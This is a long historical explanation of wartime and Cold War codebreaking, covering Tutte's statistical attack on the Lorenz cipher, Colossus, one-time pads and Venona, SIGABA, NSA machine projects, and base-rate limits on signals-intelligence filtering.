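The Germans spent heavily on new rotors, reflectors and switches when changes to their procedures could have done more damage to the Allied effort. A separate key list for weather reports would have prevented the codebreakers from getting back into Shark in December 1942. They would still have found the three-rotor settings for the weather reports, but those settings would not have helped them read other U-boat messages.

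Separate key sheets for the two reflectors would have had a similar effect in 1944. If a whole network had also changed to the new reflector on the same day, the bombes would have had no messages using the old one to attack. The codebreakers would have needed a long crib and Duenna, or weeks of work by hand, to find each new wiring. The armed forces had ordered enough reflectors in 1940 to make at least some changes of this kind, although fitting and rewiring them took effort. A ban on sending the same text in two systems would have taken almost no effort and removed the evidence that exposed the fourth rotor's wiring and the Uhr.

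Random padding would probably have been the most effective simple change against the ordinary three-rotor bombes. A bombe needed a crib in a known place. If every operator had typed between 0 and 25 random letters before starting the message, a 14-letter crib at the beginning of the text could have been in any of 26 places. Because Enigma never enciphered a letter to itself, the codebreakers could have ruled out about 11 of these, leaving about 15 menus to run instead of one. Bletchley Park ran 9,193 jobs in 1943. Fifteen times as many would have been about 138,000, nearly four times the number it ran in the whole war. The padding would have added an average of about a dozen letters to each message.

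By May 1944 the Germans were changing the plugboard three times a day, so the codebreakers had three times as many keys to find. The Germans stopped on 10 June because their own operators were making too many mistakes.

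## Colossus and statistical testing of the Lorenz cipher, 1941–1945

The German army used Enigma for much of its radio traffic, but Berlin and the army group headquarters exchanged their most important messages by enciphered teleprinter. They used the Lorenz company's SZ40 cipher machine, which Bletchley Park called Tunny. The bombes, which contained copies of Enigma's rotors, were useless against Tunny. The codebreakers instead scored trial settings by how well they fitted the ciphertext, and they built the electronic machine Colossus to do the counting.

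### How the Lorenz machine worked

A teleprinter sends each character as five signals, each on or off. Bletchley Park wrote a cross for on and a dot for off, so M was ••xxx and N was ••xx•. Five signals allow 32 combinations, enough for the alphabet, a space and a few controls, such as the shift from letters to figures.

The Lorenz machine produced a stream of key characters and added them one by one to the characters of the message. Two signals that are the same add up to a dot, and two that differ add up to a cross. For example, M plus N is ••••x, the code for T. Adding N to T gives M again, so the receiving machine recovered the message by adding the same key. The process was automatic, and the operators never saw the ciphertext.

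Twelve wheels produced the key. Each had adjustable cams around its rim, which the operator set in a pattern of dots and crosses.

| Wheels | Cams on each | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | One place at every character |
| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All together or not at all |
| Two motor wheels | 61, 37 | Controlled when the psi wheels moved |

Each of the five signals, or channels, had its own chi wheel and psi wheel, and the key was the sum of the two. To read a message, the codebreakers needed the cam patterns and the starting positions of the wheels. At first the Germans changed the motor wheels' patterns daily, the chi patterns monthly and the psi patterns monthly or quarterly. The starting positions changed with every message, and there were about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of them.

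### The repeated message of August 1941

In 1941 operators announced the wheel starting positions with 12 letters at the head of each message. On 30 August the British intercepted two long messages from Vienna to Athens that both began HQIBPEXEZMUG. According to Copeland in *Colossus*, atmospheric noise had spoiled the first transmission and the receiving operator had asked for it again. The sender reset the wheels to the same positions but made abbreviations and other small changes to the message. Codebreakers call two messages enciphered with the same stretch of key a depth.

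John Tiltman, a veteran codebreaker, added the two ciphertexts together. The key cancelled out, leaving the sum of the two versions of the original message. An exact repeat would have left only dots, but these versions no longer lined up. Tiltman could guess a word in one version, add it to the sum and see whether the result was sensible German from the other. In Copeland's example, "geheim" (secret) produces "eratta", which is evidently part of "Militaerattache". Completing that word then reveals more of the first version.

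The work took about ten days. Tiltman recalled in his lecture *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* that he recovered 3,976 consecutive characters of key. He could not tell which plaintext belonged to which ciphertext, and so which of two possible keys was right, until he reached the end of the shorter message.

For several months nobody could work out what kind of machine had produced this key. Then the Research Section gave a copy to W. T. Tutte, a young mathematician who had trained as a chemist. As Tutte recalled in *FISH and I*, he wrote out the first channel in rows of 575 signals and looked for patterns that repeated directly below one another. He had little faith in the idea but "thought it best to seem busy". He chose 575 because the 12-letter groups seemed to use 25 different letters in most positions but only 23 in the last, and 23 × 25 = 575.

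The repeats ran diagonally, so Tutte tried rows of 574 and then 41, one of its factors, which worked even better. A wheel with 41 positions was evidently contributing to the channel. The rest came from a wheel with 43 positions that sometimes stood still. His colleagues helped analyse the other channels, and by January 1942 they had worked out the whole machine without seeing one.

The Germans sent a long depth and used psi patterns with too many runs of the same signal. Tutte thought they could have got away with either mistake alone.

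From July to October 1942, the Testery, a section under Major Ralph Tester, read nearly every message by hand. The Germans then replaced the 12-letter groups with numbers that referred to a printed list of starting positions. The codebreakers could still solve depths, which sometimes gave them the cam patterns, but they had no way to find the starting positions for other messages.

### Tutte's statistical test

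In November 1942 Tutte found a way to test starting positions from the changes between successive characters, without a crib or a depth. A codebreaker took the difference of a stream by adding each character to the next. A dot in the result meant that the signal had stayed the same, and a cross meant that it had changed. Whenever the psi wheels stood still, their difference was a dot in all five channels.

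The Germans had partly guarded against this. By March 1942 they were choosing patterns that gave each psi channel equal numbers of dots and crosses in its difference. For example, if the psi wheels stood still at 30 per cent of characters, the difference at those characters was always a dot, so it had to be a cross at about 71 per cent of the rest to restore the balance. A count on one channel would then show nothing unusual.

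The Germans had balanced dots and crosses within each channel, but all the psi wheels moved together, so crosses in one channel tended to coincide with crosses in another. When the wheels moved, the differences in two channels agreed at about 59 per cent of characters (0.71² + 0.29²). When the wheels stood still, the differences always agreed. Overall, they agreed at about 71 per cent of characters, and adding them gave a dot wherever they agreed.

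German text had a similar bias. The word "Spruchnummer" (message number), with a space on either side, gives:

| | space | S | P | R | U | C | H | N | U | M | M | E | R | space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | • | x | • | • | x | • | • | • | x | • | • | x | • | • |
| Channel 2 | • | • | x | x | x | x | • | • | x | • | • | • | x | • |
| Sum | • | x | x | x | • | x | • | • | • | • | • | x | x | • |
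| Change from the previous sum | | x | • | • | x | x | x | • | • | • | • | x | • | x |

Seven of the 13 changes are dots. In the messages Tutte examined, about 60 per cent of the changes were dots, partly because operators often pressed the shift keys twice around punctuation. A repeated character produces a dot in every channel.

Using the sum of channels 1 and 2 throughout,

difference of ciphertext = difference of chi + difference of psi + difference of message

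Tutte took the psi term to be a dot about 70 per cent of the time and the message term about 60 per cent. Their sum is a dot when both are dots or both are crosses, which happens for 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, or 54 per cent, of characters. For those characters, the ciphertext's difference matches that of the chi wheels. Tutte expected the two to agree up to 55 per cent of the time in favourable cases, compared with 50 per cent at wrong starting positions.

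The test therefore had four steps:

1. Add the first two channels of the ciphertext and take the difference.
2. Do the same for the first two chi wheels, from a trial pair of starting positions.
3. Count how often the two results agree.
4. Repeat for every other pair of starting positions.

The two wheels have 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs of starting positions, compared with about 22 million combinations for all five chi wheels. Once the codebreakers had found the positions of these two, they could use similar counts to find the others one or two at a time.

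Copeland points out that the test would have failed if the psi wheels had moved independently of one another, or at every character like the chi wheels. The Germans had added the irregular movement to strengthen the cipher.

### Scoring 1,271 settings

Suppose a message has 5,000 characters and the right setting gives 55 per cent agreement. It should score about 2,750, while wrong settings average 2,500. Scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of ½ × √5,000, or about 35. The right setting should therefore score about seven standard deviations above the wrong settings' average. The highest of the 1,270 wrong settings would usually be only a little over three above it, so the right one would stand out. A machine that reads 5,000 characters a second could test each setting in one second and all 1,271 in about 21 minutes.

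The right setting is harder to distinguish in a shorter message. With 1,250 characters and the same 55 per cent agreement, it would score only 3.5 standard deviations above average, close to the best wrong setting. The wartime history by Good, Michie and Timms, published in 2015 in *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park*, gives the scores the codebreakers required. For a pair of wheels, they called a setting "certain" at 4.5 standard deviations, which meant odds of 50 to 1 on, and "good" at 4.0, or 6 to 1 on. For a single wheel, 3.8 was enough to call a setting "certain", because there were fewer wrong settings that could score well by chance.

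Good and colleagues also list roughly how long a message had to be for different patterns on the 37-cam motor wheel. The more dots this wheel had, the more often the psi wheels stood still. The table compares their figures with the length at which the right setting should average four standard deviations, calculated as above with 60 per cent dots in the message term.

| Dots on the motor wheel | Psi wheels still | Expected agreement | Calculated length | Bletchley Park's rough minimum |
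|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 52.5% | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 18 | 24% | 53.2% | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| 21 | 28% | 54.0% | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 24 | 32% | 54.8% | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 27 | 36% | 55.7% | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The calculation matches the wartime figures more closely than their accuracy justifies, since Good and colleagues warn that the figures have a very large probable error. But it explains why the figures vary so much. Raising the agreement from 52.5 to 55.7 per cent reduces the length needed by about four-fifths.

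### Heath Robinson and Colossus

The codebreakers first tried Tutte's test by hand, with paper stencils. At one comparison a second, one person working 40 hours a week would take about 44 weeks to make the 6.4 million comparisons needed for the 5,000-character example. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician in the Research Section, once estimated that the hand calculations for a single long message would take several hundred years, though he presumably meant a much fuller search. He suggested using electronic counters like those Cambridge physicists had built to count subatomic particles.

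His first machine began operating in June 1943, in a new section called the Newmanry. The staff named it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated contraptions. It compared two loops of punched paper tape, one carrying the ciphertext and the other the chi patterns. The paper stretched, the tapes slipped out of step, and the machine could give different counts for the same job. One letter missing from a tape of 3,000 could ruin a run, and an unnoticed mistake could take days to trace.

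In its first three months the section never solved more than three messages in a week. It then introduced checks at every stage, which took up about half the working time. Any proposal for a new procedure had to include the checks it would need.

Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer who had worked on Heath Robinson, proposed a machine that would generate the chi patterns electronically and so need only one tape. It required between one and two thousand electronic valves, which Bletchley Park thought would be too unreliable. Flowers had already built telephone equipment with more than 3,000, and he knew that valves rarely failed if left on. He built the machine, Colossus, at the Post Office's research station without an order from Bletchley Park. It attacked its first message on 5 February 1944 and soon more than doubled the Newmanry's output.

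| | By hand | Heath Robinson | First Colossus | Later Colossi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per second | 1 (assumed) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Time for the 5,000-character example | 44 weeks | 53 minutes | 21 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Main parts | Paper stencils | Relays and up to two dozen valves | About 1,600 valves | About 2,400 valves |
| Reliability | Slips in counting | Tapes out of step, counts that varied | No second tape, steadier counters | As the first |
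| Number | – | 12 ordered, 3 in use by early 1944 | 1 | 9 by May 1945 |

The later machines read the tape no faster, but five counters let them test five settings at once. Good and colleagues record the valves and staff required, but not the cost in pounds. By the end of the war the Newmanry had 272 Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service) and 27 men. That is about 30 people for each Colossus, compared with nine for each bombe, although many of the Newmanry's staff prepared tapes or did calculations on paper.

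### Scores instead of stops

A bombe rejected a setting if it found a contradiction, so one wrong letter in the crib could make it miss the right key. Colossus needed no crib, and a wrong letter in the ciphertext affected at most two of its comparisons. A missing letter did more damage because it put the rest of the message out of step with the wheels.

The operators could also control how many wrong settings they had to check. When Colossus tested a pair of wheels, they normally had it print only scores at least 2.5 standard deviations above average, which about eight of the 1,271 settings would reach by chance. A higher limit would have reduced the checking somewhat but increased the risk of missing the right setting. With a bombe, the number of false stops depended on the menu, and the codebreakers could reduce it only by finding a better crib or adding another test.

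The codebreakers could also combine scores from separate tests. In one case, a setting for the third and fourth chi wheels together scored 3.9 standard deviations, and a separate test of the third wheel scored 2.4. Neither score was even "good" alone, but together they made both wheels' settings "certain". The codebreakers added up the evidence in decibans, as Hut 8 had done in Banburismus.

### The Newmanry and the Testery

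The Newmanry found the chi settings and removed the chi wheels' contribution from the ciphertext. This left the German text added to the psi key, which the Testery solved by hand. Whenever the psi wheels stood still, the same psi character occurred several times in a row. A full stop took four teleprinter characters, and an experienced codebreaker could recognise JNKH as a full stop added to TTTT. The codebreaker then guessed the German on either side and checked that it made sense and that the psi key it implied was plausible.

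If the cam patterns were known, codebreakers could find the psi wheels' positions from about ten characters of those wheels' own sequence. The motor wheels usually needed a stretch of at least 120 characters. The work required good German, familiarity with the operators' habits and what Good and colleagues describe as "the power of instantaneous mental addition".

Tester's staff at first found Newman's machines rather funny. In December 1943 the Germans began to let the message affect the movement of the psi wheels. This ended depths, and the Testery could no longer manage without the machines. The Germans gave up this feature from September 1944 because it caused them more trouble than it was worth.

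From August 1944 the Germans changed all the cam patterns every day. To recover the chi patterns, the Newmanry needed a message of about 4,000 characters or more. The staff entered the differences from the first two channels in a grid of 41 by 31 squares, one for each pair of cams. They used a provisional pattern for one wheel to estimate the other, then went back and forth until the patterns settled. About 18 Wrens on each shift did these calculations, and three Colossi completed the patterns. The Newmanry could use the completed patterns for all that day's messages on the same link.

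By the end of 1944 there were enough Colossi to find all twelve wheel positions for many messages. The final check used three teleprinter characters that should never appear in the German text. A correct solution normally contained a stretch of about 200 characters without any of them. In random text, the chance that such a stretch starts at any given place is about three in a billion.

### Short messages and weak evidence

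At the rough minimum lengths, the right setting would fall below the "good" mark about half the time, so the operators often had to decide what to do with a doubtful score. One message of 6,020 characters gave a best score of only 3.7 standard deviations. The operator counted again in sections and found the agreement stopped at about the 4,500th character, which suggested the interceptors had missed or added a letter there. Counting only the first 4,500 characters raised the score to 4.1, and further tests confirmed all five chi wheels. A separate test then showed that the rest of the message was one place out of step.

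The operator had also missed a better test. Good and colleagues note that a count already available gave reason to try the third and fourth wheels together, which would have scored 7.9.

The codebreakers called it "flogging" when they tried every possible method on a difficult message. They did this if the message was important, if they had nothing else to do or, Good and colleagues admit, "for ostentatious display". They could test three wheels at once, but this took about ten hours and rarely offered much advantage. If they were sure of only some of the chi wheels, the Testery could try to work from those. Otherwise, they abandoned the message and sent the tape back to the registry.

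## Ciphers that machines could not break, 1943–1980

The Newmanry gave up on a Lorenz message when no wheel setting scored well enough, although a longer message or a better test might have revealed the right one. Machines could do far less against some other ciphers, because either no test could recognise the right key or codebreakers could find no part of the key to test on its own.

### Why no test works on a one-time pad

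A one-time pad is a set of printed pages of random letters or digits, of which the sender and receiver each hold a copy. The sender adds one letter of the pad to each letter of the message and never uses those pad letters again. If A counts as 0 and Z as 25, and the count starts again at 0 after 25, the message ATTACK and the pad letters XMCKLB give the ciphertext XFVKNL.

A codebreaker who intercepts XFVKNL has 26⁶ possible keys to try, or 308,915,776. Three of them give these results:

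| Key tried | Resulting message |
|---|---|
| XMCKLB | ATTACK |
| UBQGAI | DEFEND |
| GBCCWH | RETIRE |

The full list of results contains every string of six letters exactly once, including every six-letter word. Any other six-letter ciphertext would produce the same strings in a different order, so a faster machine would finish the list sooner but would not help identify the original message.

Turing's method of weighing evidence leads to the same conclusion. Whatever the six-letter message is, a random pad has a 1 in 308,915,776 chance of turning it into XFVKNL, so the ciphertext gives zero decibans of evidence for or against any message. A codebreaker who thought ATTACK twice as likely as RETIRE before seeing the ciphertext should still think so afterward. Shannon proved that this holds for messages of any length and called the property perfect secrecy. More ciphertext does not help,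 because each new letter is encrypted with another unknown key letter, so the message never reaches its unicity distance.

This security takes a lot of work. An Enigma network needed one new entry in a key list each day, however much its operators sent. Pad users need a new letter of key for every letter of every message, and someone has to deliver a copy to the other end beforehand. A busy service can therefore save a great deal of work by using pages twice.

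### Venona

Soviet embassies, trade offices and intelligence stations used one-time pads during the Second World War. A clerk replaced the words of a message with numbers from a codebook, then added digits from the pad without carrying, so that 7 plus 6 became 3. According to the website Fourmilab, the German invasion of 1941 increased message traffic so much that Soviet cryptographers could not produce and distribute enough pads. They reused some pages, shuffling them into a different order and sending them to other posts.

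On 1 February 1943, according to NSA's *The Venona Story*, the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service began a small, secret programme, later known as Venona, to study these messages. The codebreakers first had to find out whether any two messages shared a page, and Burke writes that this took "endless rounds" of work on punched-card machines.

Sorting machines made the search manageable by bringing identical groups together, so nobody had to compare every pair of messages. Suppose clerks punch the first five groups of each of 10,000 messages onto cards, with five digits in each group. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of messages, about 2,500 would have the same group in the same place by chance, which is too many to be useful. But the expected number of pairs that match by chance in two places is only about 0.05. Two messages that used the same page and began with the same standard phrases would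 match in several places. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving as an army lieutenant, found the first reused pages with a search of this kind in the autumn of 1943, in messages about trade.

Once the codebreakers had found a pair, they could remove the pad by subtraction. With invented numbers:

| | First message | Second message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code group | 31724 | 84059 | 57775 |
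| Pad digits | 59613 | 59613 | 00000 |
| Cipher group | 80337 | 33662 | 57775 |

The difference between the cipher groups equals the difference between the code groups. If an analyst guesses that the first code group is 31724, the second must be 84059.

Tiltman had used the same principle on the two Lorenz messages of August 1941, but he could guess German words and see whether more German appeared. Removing a Soviet pad left numbers from a codebook that the Americans did not have. They had to work out what each number meant from where it occurred. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, made early progress with the numbers that clerks used to spell out foreign names letter by letter. Each proposed meaning had to make sense wherever the number appeared, and each correct meaning made the neighbouring numbers easier to guess.

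This part of the work was slow and needed people who knew Russian. According to Fourmilab, the Americans worked from 1943 to 1980 and decoded more than 5,000 pages of cables, some only partially. That is an average of about 135 pages a year, and the pages came from roughly 3,000 messages. Messages whose pad pages the Soviets had used only once stayed unreadable, and Burke notes that the codebreakers read only part of the traffic they intercepted.

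Most of the messages were years old by the time anyone could read them, which would usually count as a success for the cipher by Shannon's practical standard. But a spy's identity can stay valuable for years, and the old cables helped the Americans find Soviet spy rings, including people who had passed on atomic secrets. The programme remained secret until July 1995, when the director of central intelligence released the first translations (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996).

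### SIGABA and irregular rotor movement

One-time pads were impractical for the huge volume of American military traffic. For their most secret messages, the US Army and Navy used SIGABA, a rotor machine that no enemy is known to have broken during the war.

SIGABA had fifteen rotors in three rows of five. One row, the cipher rotors, enciphered the message, and the other ten rotors controlled which cipher rotors moved. At each keystroke, current entered the five control rotors at four points and came out at places that depended on the rotors' positions. It then passed through five smaller index rotors to the magnets that moved the cipher rotors. Between one and four of the cipher rotors then moved forward. Some of the control rotors also turned, so the next keystroke could move a different combination of cipher rotors.

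The attacks on Enigma depended on the regular movement of its rotors, and even one unexpected move of the middle rotor could ruin a bombe run. A codebreaker attacking SIGABA faced a similar uncertainty after every letter.

There are 30 ways to move any one to four of the five rotors. A 14-letter crib involves 13 movements, which gives 30¹³, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹, conceivable sequences. The machine could not produce all of these, but the codebreaker would have had to guess the settings of the other ten rotors as well to know which ones were possible.

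Testing the cipher rotors alone would not have rejected many wrong guesses. From a wrong starting position, each of the 30 possible rotor movements has about a 1 in 26 chance of producing the next cipher letter. On average, slightly more than one movement fits, so a wrong guess can usually survive from one letter to the next. A bombe could reject a wrong Enigma setting because the setting determined the next rotor position.

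Irregular movement alone did not make a cipher machine secure. The Lorenz machine's psi wheels moved irregularly, but they all moved together, and Tutte's test relied on that. SIGABA moved its rotors in changing combinations. It also had no reflector, so a letter could encipher to itself, and codebreakers could not rule out positions for a crib as they did with Enigma.

No break of SIGABA is known, but this is weaker evidence of its security than a failed attack by a well-equipped opponent would be. The Americans guarded the machines closely, and the Germans never captured one and had nothing like the bombe programme to use against them. SIGABA was also too heavy and expensive for front-line units, which used weaker ciphers. But its designers had made the rotor movement part of the secret, whereas the German navy's extra Enigma rotors only gave the bombes more wheel orders to test.

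### The losses of 1948

After the war, Britain and the United States turned to Soviet cipher machines. Burke reports that by late 1946 they expected to be able to exploit four of the most important Soviet systems. In early 1948 the Americans decided to spend heavily on two electronic machines, Pluto and Hiawatha, mainly to attack a cipher they called Longfellow. Pluto cost a third of a million dollars and could test a million settings a minute, about 400 times as many as a three-rotor bombe. OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking office, promised a million dollars for Hiawatha, the electronic successor to the bombe that its engineers had wanted for years.

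Work on Hiawatha began in March. On 11 April the Soviets stopped using Longfellow, and the navy cancelled Hiawatha. Howard Campaigne, one of OP-20-G's leading mathematicians, called the whole story one of "too little too late" and complained that Longfellow had been in use for five years before the Americans were ready to read it in quantity.

By 1949 the Soviets had also replaced the other three systems, perhaps because an American had betrayed the secret. The change was more thorough than any the Germans had made with Enigma. During the war, codebreakers had often got into a new system because some operators were still using the old one. The Soviets left few such openings, and their new machines were better protected against operators' mistakes. American codebreakers later called the period their "Dark Ages".

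### Looking for mistakes by machine

One important Soviet system, which the Americans called Albatross, remained in use. The codebreakers could not search for its key directly, so they looked for depths and other errors, which they called "busts", that might expose a weakness. Searching less than a week's traffic on a wartime comparing machine would have taken 166,000 hours, or about 19 years.

In 1950 a Minnesota company, Engineering Research Associates, built a faster machine called Robin. It ran two loops of punched tape past a light-sensitive reader at thirty miles an hour and compared 5,000 characters a second. One loop was ten characters shorter, so the messages lined up differently each time around without the machine having to stop. Robin reached only a third of the speed the codebreakers had asked for, but they were impressed and soon had fifteen.

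The Robins ran two shifts a day for about five years and compared a million Albatross messages with one another, or about 500 billion pairs. The search found 138 busts, but the codebreakers could not exploit Albatross. The machines made so many comparisons practical, but the messages contained too few mistakes for them to find.

In the mid-1950s IBM built Duchess, a machine that cost more than $700,000, to look for reused one-time pads. It could make up to a million subtractions an hour and check whether each result looked promising. The agency hoped for another success like Venona. Duchess could perform the same subtraction as the Venona analysts, but the method only worked when two messages shared a pad page, and the Soviets were now using their pads properly.

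### Special-purpose machines and the Pendergrass report

Hiawatha's cancellation illustrated a problem that OP-20-G had been discussing since 1946. OP-20-G's wartime machines had their methods built into the wiring. Burke explains in *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document* that the navy's engineers knew a slight change in an enemy cipher could make an expensive machine useless. A replacement could take two years to build.

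In the summer of 1946, OP-20-G sent James Pendergrass to a course on electronic computers at the University of Pennsylvania. The speakers described a machine that could do any calculation given the right program. Nobody had finished building one, but Pendergrass came back convinced that the navy needed one. His report that October included programs for attacking Enigma and for imitating the Hagelin cipher machine. In December he and Campaigne added a program to do the work of Duenna, the machine that had found the wiring of Enigma's pluggable reflector.

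Pendergrass did not claim that a computer would be faster at everything. He argued that one computer could do every job done by OP-20-G's existing machines, and many of them more quickly. He estimated that it could run an ordinary Enigma problem in seven minutes. The comparison looks much less favourable when the price is included:

| | Bombe | General-purpose computer |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one Enigma run | 20 minutes, plus setup | 7 minutes (estimate) |
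| Price | $45,000 | $950,000 (hardware for Atlas, the navy's first) |
| Runs per hour for about $950,000 | 63, on 21 bombes | 9 |

For the price of one computer, the navy could have bought enough bombes to do seven times as many runs. This leaves out operators and setup, which would have narrowed the gap, but the special-purpose bombes were still clearly better value for a cipher that stayed the same. A computer was worth the extra money only if the problem kept changing. The loss of Longfellow eighteen months later was a good argument for buying one.

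Burke points out, however, that Pendergrass did not report how long it took to write the programs. When the army's codebreakers finished their own computer, Abner, in 1952, it had cost twice the original estimate of $300,000. It also needed $130,000 worth of programmers' time a year.

The early computers were unreliable too. In 1950 the codebreakers borrowed SEAC, a computer at the National Bureau of Standards, to generate tables for naval call signs. They had calculated that it would take 20 seconds to produce a table that took five hours by hand. The first session lasted twelve hours, and they had to discard all the results because of machine errors. After a later run of two good hours, they decided to write another program to check everything SEAC produced. They then invited about 25 people to watch it for an afternoon and evening, but it did no useful work in that time.

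According to Burke, more than ten years passed before general-purpose computers, even with special attachments, could match the speed of dedicated codebreaking machines. So for most of the 1950s, both sides of the argument had a good case. The dedicated machines did more work for the money, while the computers could take on new problems without new hardware.

### Harvest

In 1952 the new National Security Agency (NSA) took over the merged codebreaking services of the army and navy. Some of its engineers wanted to combine computers with special-purpose machines. They designed a system called Farmer, in which a central computer would direct a group of units, each built for one codebreaking task.

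In 1955, IBM offered to supply the central computer. The fastest version would cost $3.5 million and be ready by early 1959. But IBM also wanted to sell a similar machine to nuclear weapons scientists, who needed fast arithmetic, and it decided that a separate design for the NSA would be too expensive. The result, called Harvest, was IBM's scientific computer with one codebreaking attachment and a very large tape store named Tractor. The attachment compared two streams of text and counted how often they agreed, much as earlier machines had.

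Burke gives the costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Research and design before the main contract | $1,987,000 |
| Computer, codebreaking attachment and tape store | $11,400,000 |
| Extra high-speed memory | $3,000,000 |
| First software | more than $4,000,000 |
| Overrun announced within six months of the 1959 contract | about $5,500,000 |

The first four items alone come to more than $20 million. The NSA capped its payment for part of the overrun, but by then it had spent too much to withdraw. It had already paid $3.25 million for Nomad, a data-processing machine that the manufacturer never completed, and wanted to avoid another public failure. One of its engineers, sent to oversee the work at IBM, wrote in March 1959 that the agency was "being dragged down the street" by the company it was supposed to control.

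Harvest arrived in February 1962, three years later than IBM had first offered. Its designers had hoped it would run several programs at once, but it could run only one, and the main computer had to wait while the codebreaking attachment was working. Joseph Wenger and William Friedman, two of the most respected American codebreakers, had reviewed the project in 1960 and concluded that it fell far short of expectations. Samuel Snyder, who managed it for the NSA, replied that nobody could judge its speed fairly until programmers had developed better software. His defence was reasonable, since the computer seemed likely to be extremely good at sorting and storing data, but the agency had wanted help reading Soviet ciphers, and better sorting did not provide a way to break them.

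### Whether more machines would help

By the late 1950s some of the government's scientific advisers doubted that any machine would solve the problem. William Baker, a vice president of Bell Laboratories, led a review for President Eisenhower, which concluded that cipher design had moved far ahead of codebreaking. Baker advised the NSA to stop hoping to read the strongest Soviet systems and to concentrate on weaker ones. He wanted an outside institute of mathematicians to take over the hardest problems. Friedman was so angry that he threatened to go to the White House.

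The NSA's codebreakers answered, with some evidence, that knowing the mathematics of a cipher was not enough to break it. By early 1957, after five years of work, American and British codebreakers had found two kinds of bust in a Soviet machine cipher. To exploit them, the NSA began a secret project called Hairline and asked for $20 million for its first three years. One search required about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ tests. At a billion tests a second, that would take 20 years, so the engineers designed machines that ran many tests in parallel.

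Hairline also settled part of the argument about machine design. Many of its machines used a commercial computer for control and special circuits for the tests, as the Farmer engineers had proposed. Some cost half as much as Harvest's central computer and were twenty times as powerful at their own tasks.

The agency had told the Defense Department that it might read 11 million words a month from the cipher. By 1962 Hairline was producing only a small part of that traffic, and the messages contained rather low-level information. By then the United States had spent more than $100 million on special equipment and research against Soviet cipher machines, about 25 times the cost of its wartime bombes, but it still could not read the most important Soviet systems. The NSA was learning more from unenciphered Soviet messages and from patterns in who was communicating with whom.

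## Automated filtering and human readers in signals intelligence, 1945–2020

NSA did not need to decrypt unenciphered Soviet messages, but someone who knew Russian still had to read them. Even during the war, one Enigma key could give translators hundreds of messages in a day. As telephone and data traffic grew after 1945, equipment could record far more conversations than an agency's linguists could listen to. Processing each message by machine became very cheap, and human checks, the last part of the cost formula, made up most of the expense. The agencies therefore needed quick ways to decide which messages people should read.

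### Choosing what to read

Traffic analysis is the study of who communicates with whom, when and for how long. It works even on messages that nobody can decipher. Suppose five radio stations exchange messages only with a sixth, which also sends a long message to the capital every evening. The sixth is probably a headquarters. If all six suddenly become busy, their units may be about to move, though they may also be holding an exercise. The senders can hide the pattern by keeping silent or transmitting dummy messages, but both make it harder to run an army.

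Keyword selection requires readable text. A computer compares each message with a list of words, names or addresses and keeps any message that contains one of them. Telex messages were already text, but for decades computers could select telephone calls far more easily by number than by what the callers said. A list that includes "attack" also misses conspirators who call their attack a "match", and adding "match" to the list selects messages from people discussing football.

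Contact chaining applies traffic analysis to individuals. An analyst starts with a suspect's telephone number, and a computer finds the numbers that have been in contact with it, then the numbers in contact with those.

Each of these tests detects something that often accompanies an important message, but doesn't establish that the message is important. Linguists then scan what the machines have selected and translate a small part of it, and analysts decide what the translations mean. This resembles the two-stage checking of bombe stops, but the final test is much weaker because an analyst who reads a suspicious remark may have nothing to check it against, whereas a cryptanalyst had the rest of the Enigma message.

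### Ten relevant messages in ten million

Important messages are also extremely rare, which limits even a very good filter. Suppose an agency collects ten million messages in a day and ten of them are important. Its filter catches 99 per cent of important messages and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 10 | 9.9 |
| Irrelevant | 9,999,990 | about 10,000 |
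| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,010 |

Only about one flagged message in a thousand is relevant. The odds start at a million to one against any given message being relevant, or −60 decibans in Turing's units. A flag is 990 times as likely for a relevant message as for an irrelevant one, which adds about 30 decibans, so the odds are still about a thousand to one against. This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how common relevant messages were to begin with.

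At five minutes per message, the figure used in the earlier examples, the flagged messages would take 834 hours to read. That is a day's work for about a hundred people. If the agency has only 100 hours of reading time a day and its readers take the flagged messages in random order, they will get through 1,200 of them. The table shows what they would find under different conditions:

| | Messages collected | Relevant | Irrelevant messages wrongly flagged | Relevant messages found in 100 hours |
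|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 million | 10 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Better filter | 10 million | 10 | 0.01% | 9.9 (in 84 hours) |
| Twice the collection, equally rich | 20 million | 20 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Twice the collection, poorer material | 20 million | 12 | 0.1% | 0.7 |

The better filter lets readers find about ten times as much useful material per hour. Doubling the collection doesn't help if the new material has the same share of useful messages as the old, because the readers already had more than they could read. If the share is lower, as it may well be when an agency has already tapped its best sources, they find less than before. More collection helps when the new source has a higher share than the old ones, or when the readers have time to spare.

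In practice, a filter that wrongly flags fewer messages usually also misses more of the relevant ones. This can still be worthwhile when readers are scarce. If the better filter caught only half of the relevant messages, the readers would still find five a day, four times as many as with the original system. Adding a second filter that used different evidence could do even better. If it passed 99 per cent of the relevant messages and 1 per cent of the others that reached it, the readers would have about 110 messages to read, which would take nine hours.

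However, it is hard to find out how many relevant messages a filter misses, because nobody reads what it rejects. If it missed five of the ten, a random sample of 100,000 rejected messages would have only about a 5 per cent chance of containing any of them. Reading that sample would take more than 8,000 hours.

### The intercepts of 10 September 2001

The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), by the Senate and House intelligence committees, examined what US intelligence agencies had known before the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 10 September, NSA intercepted two conversations between unidentified people abroad. Its director, Michael Hayden, testified that the speakers had terrorist connections and "believed something significant would happen on September 11". The agency translated the conversations and distributed them on 12 September.

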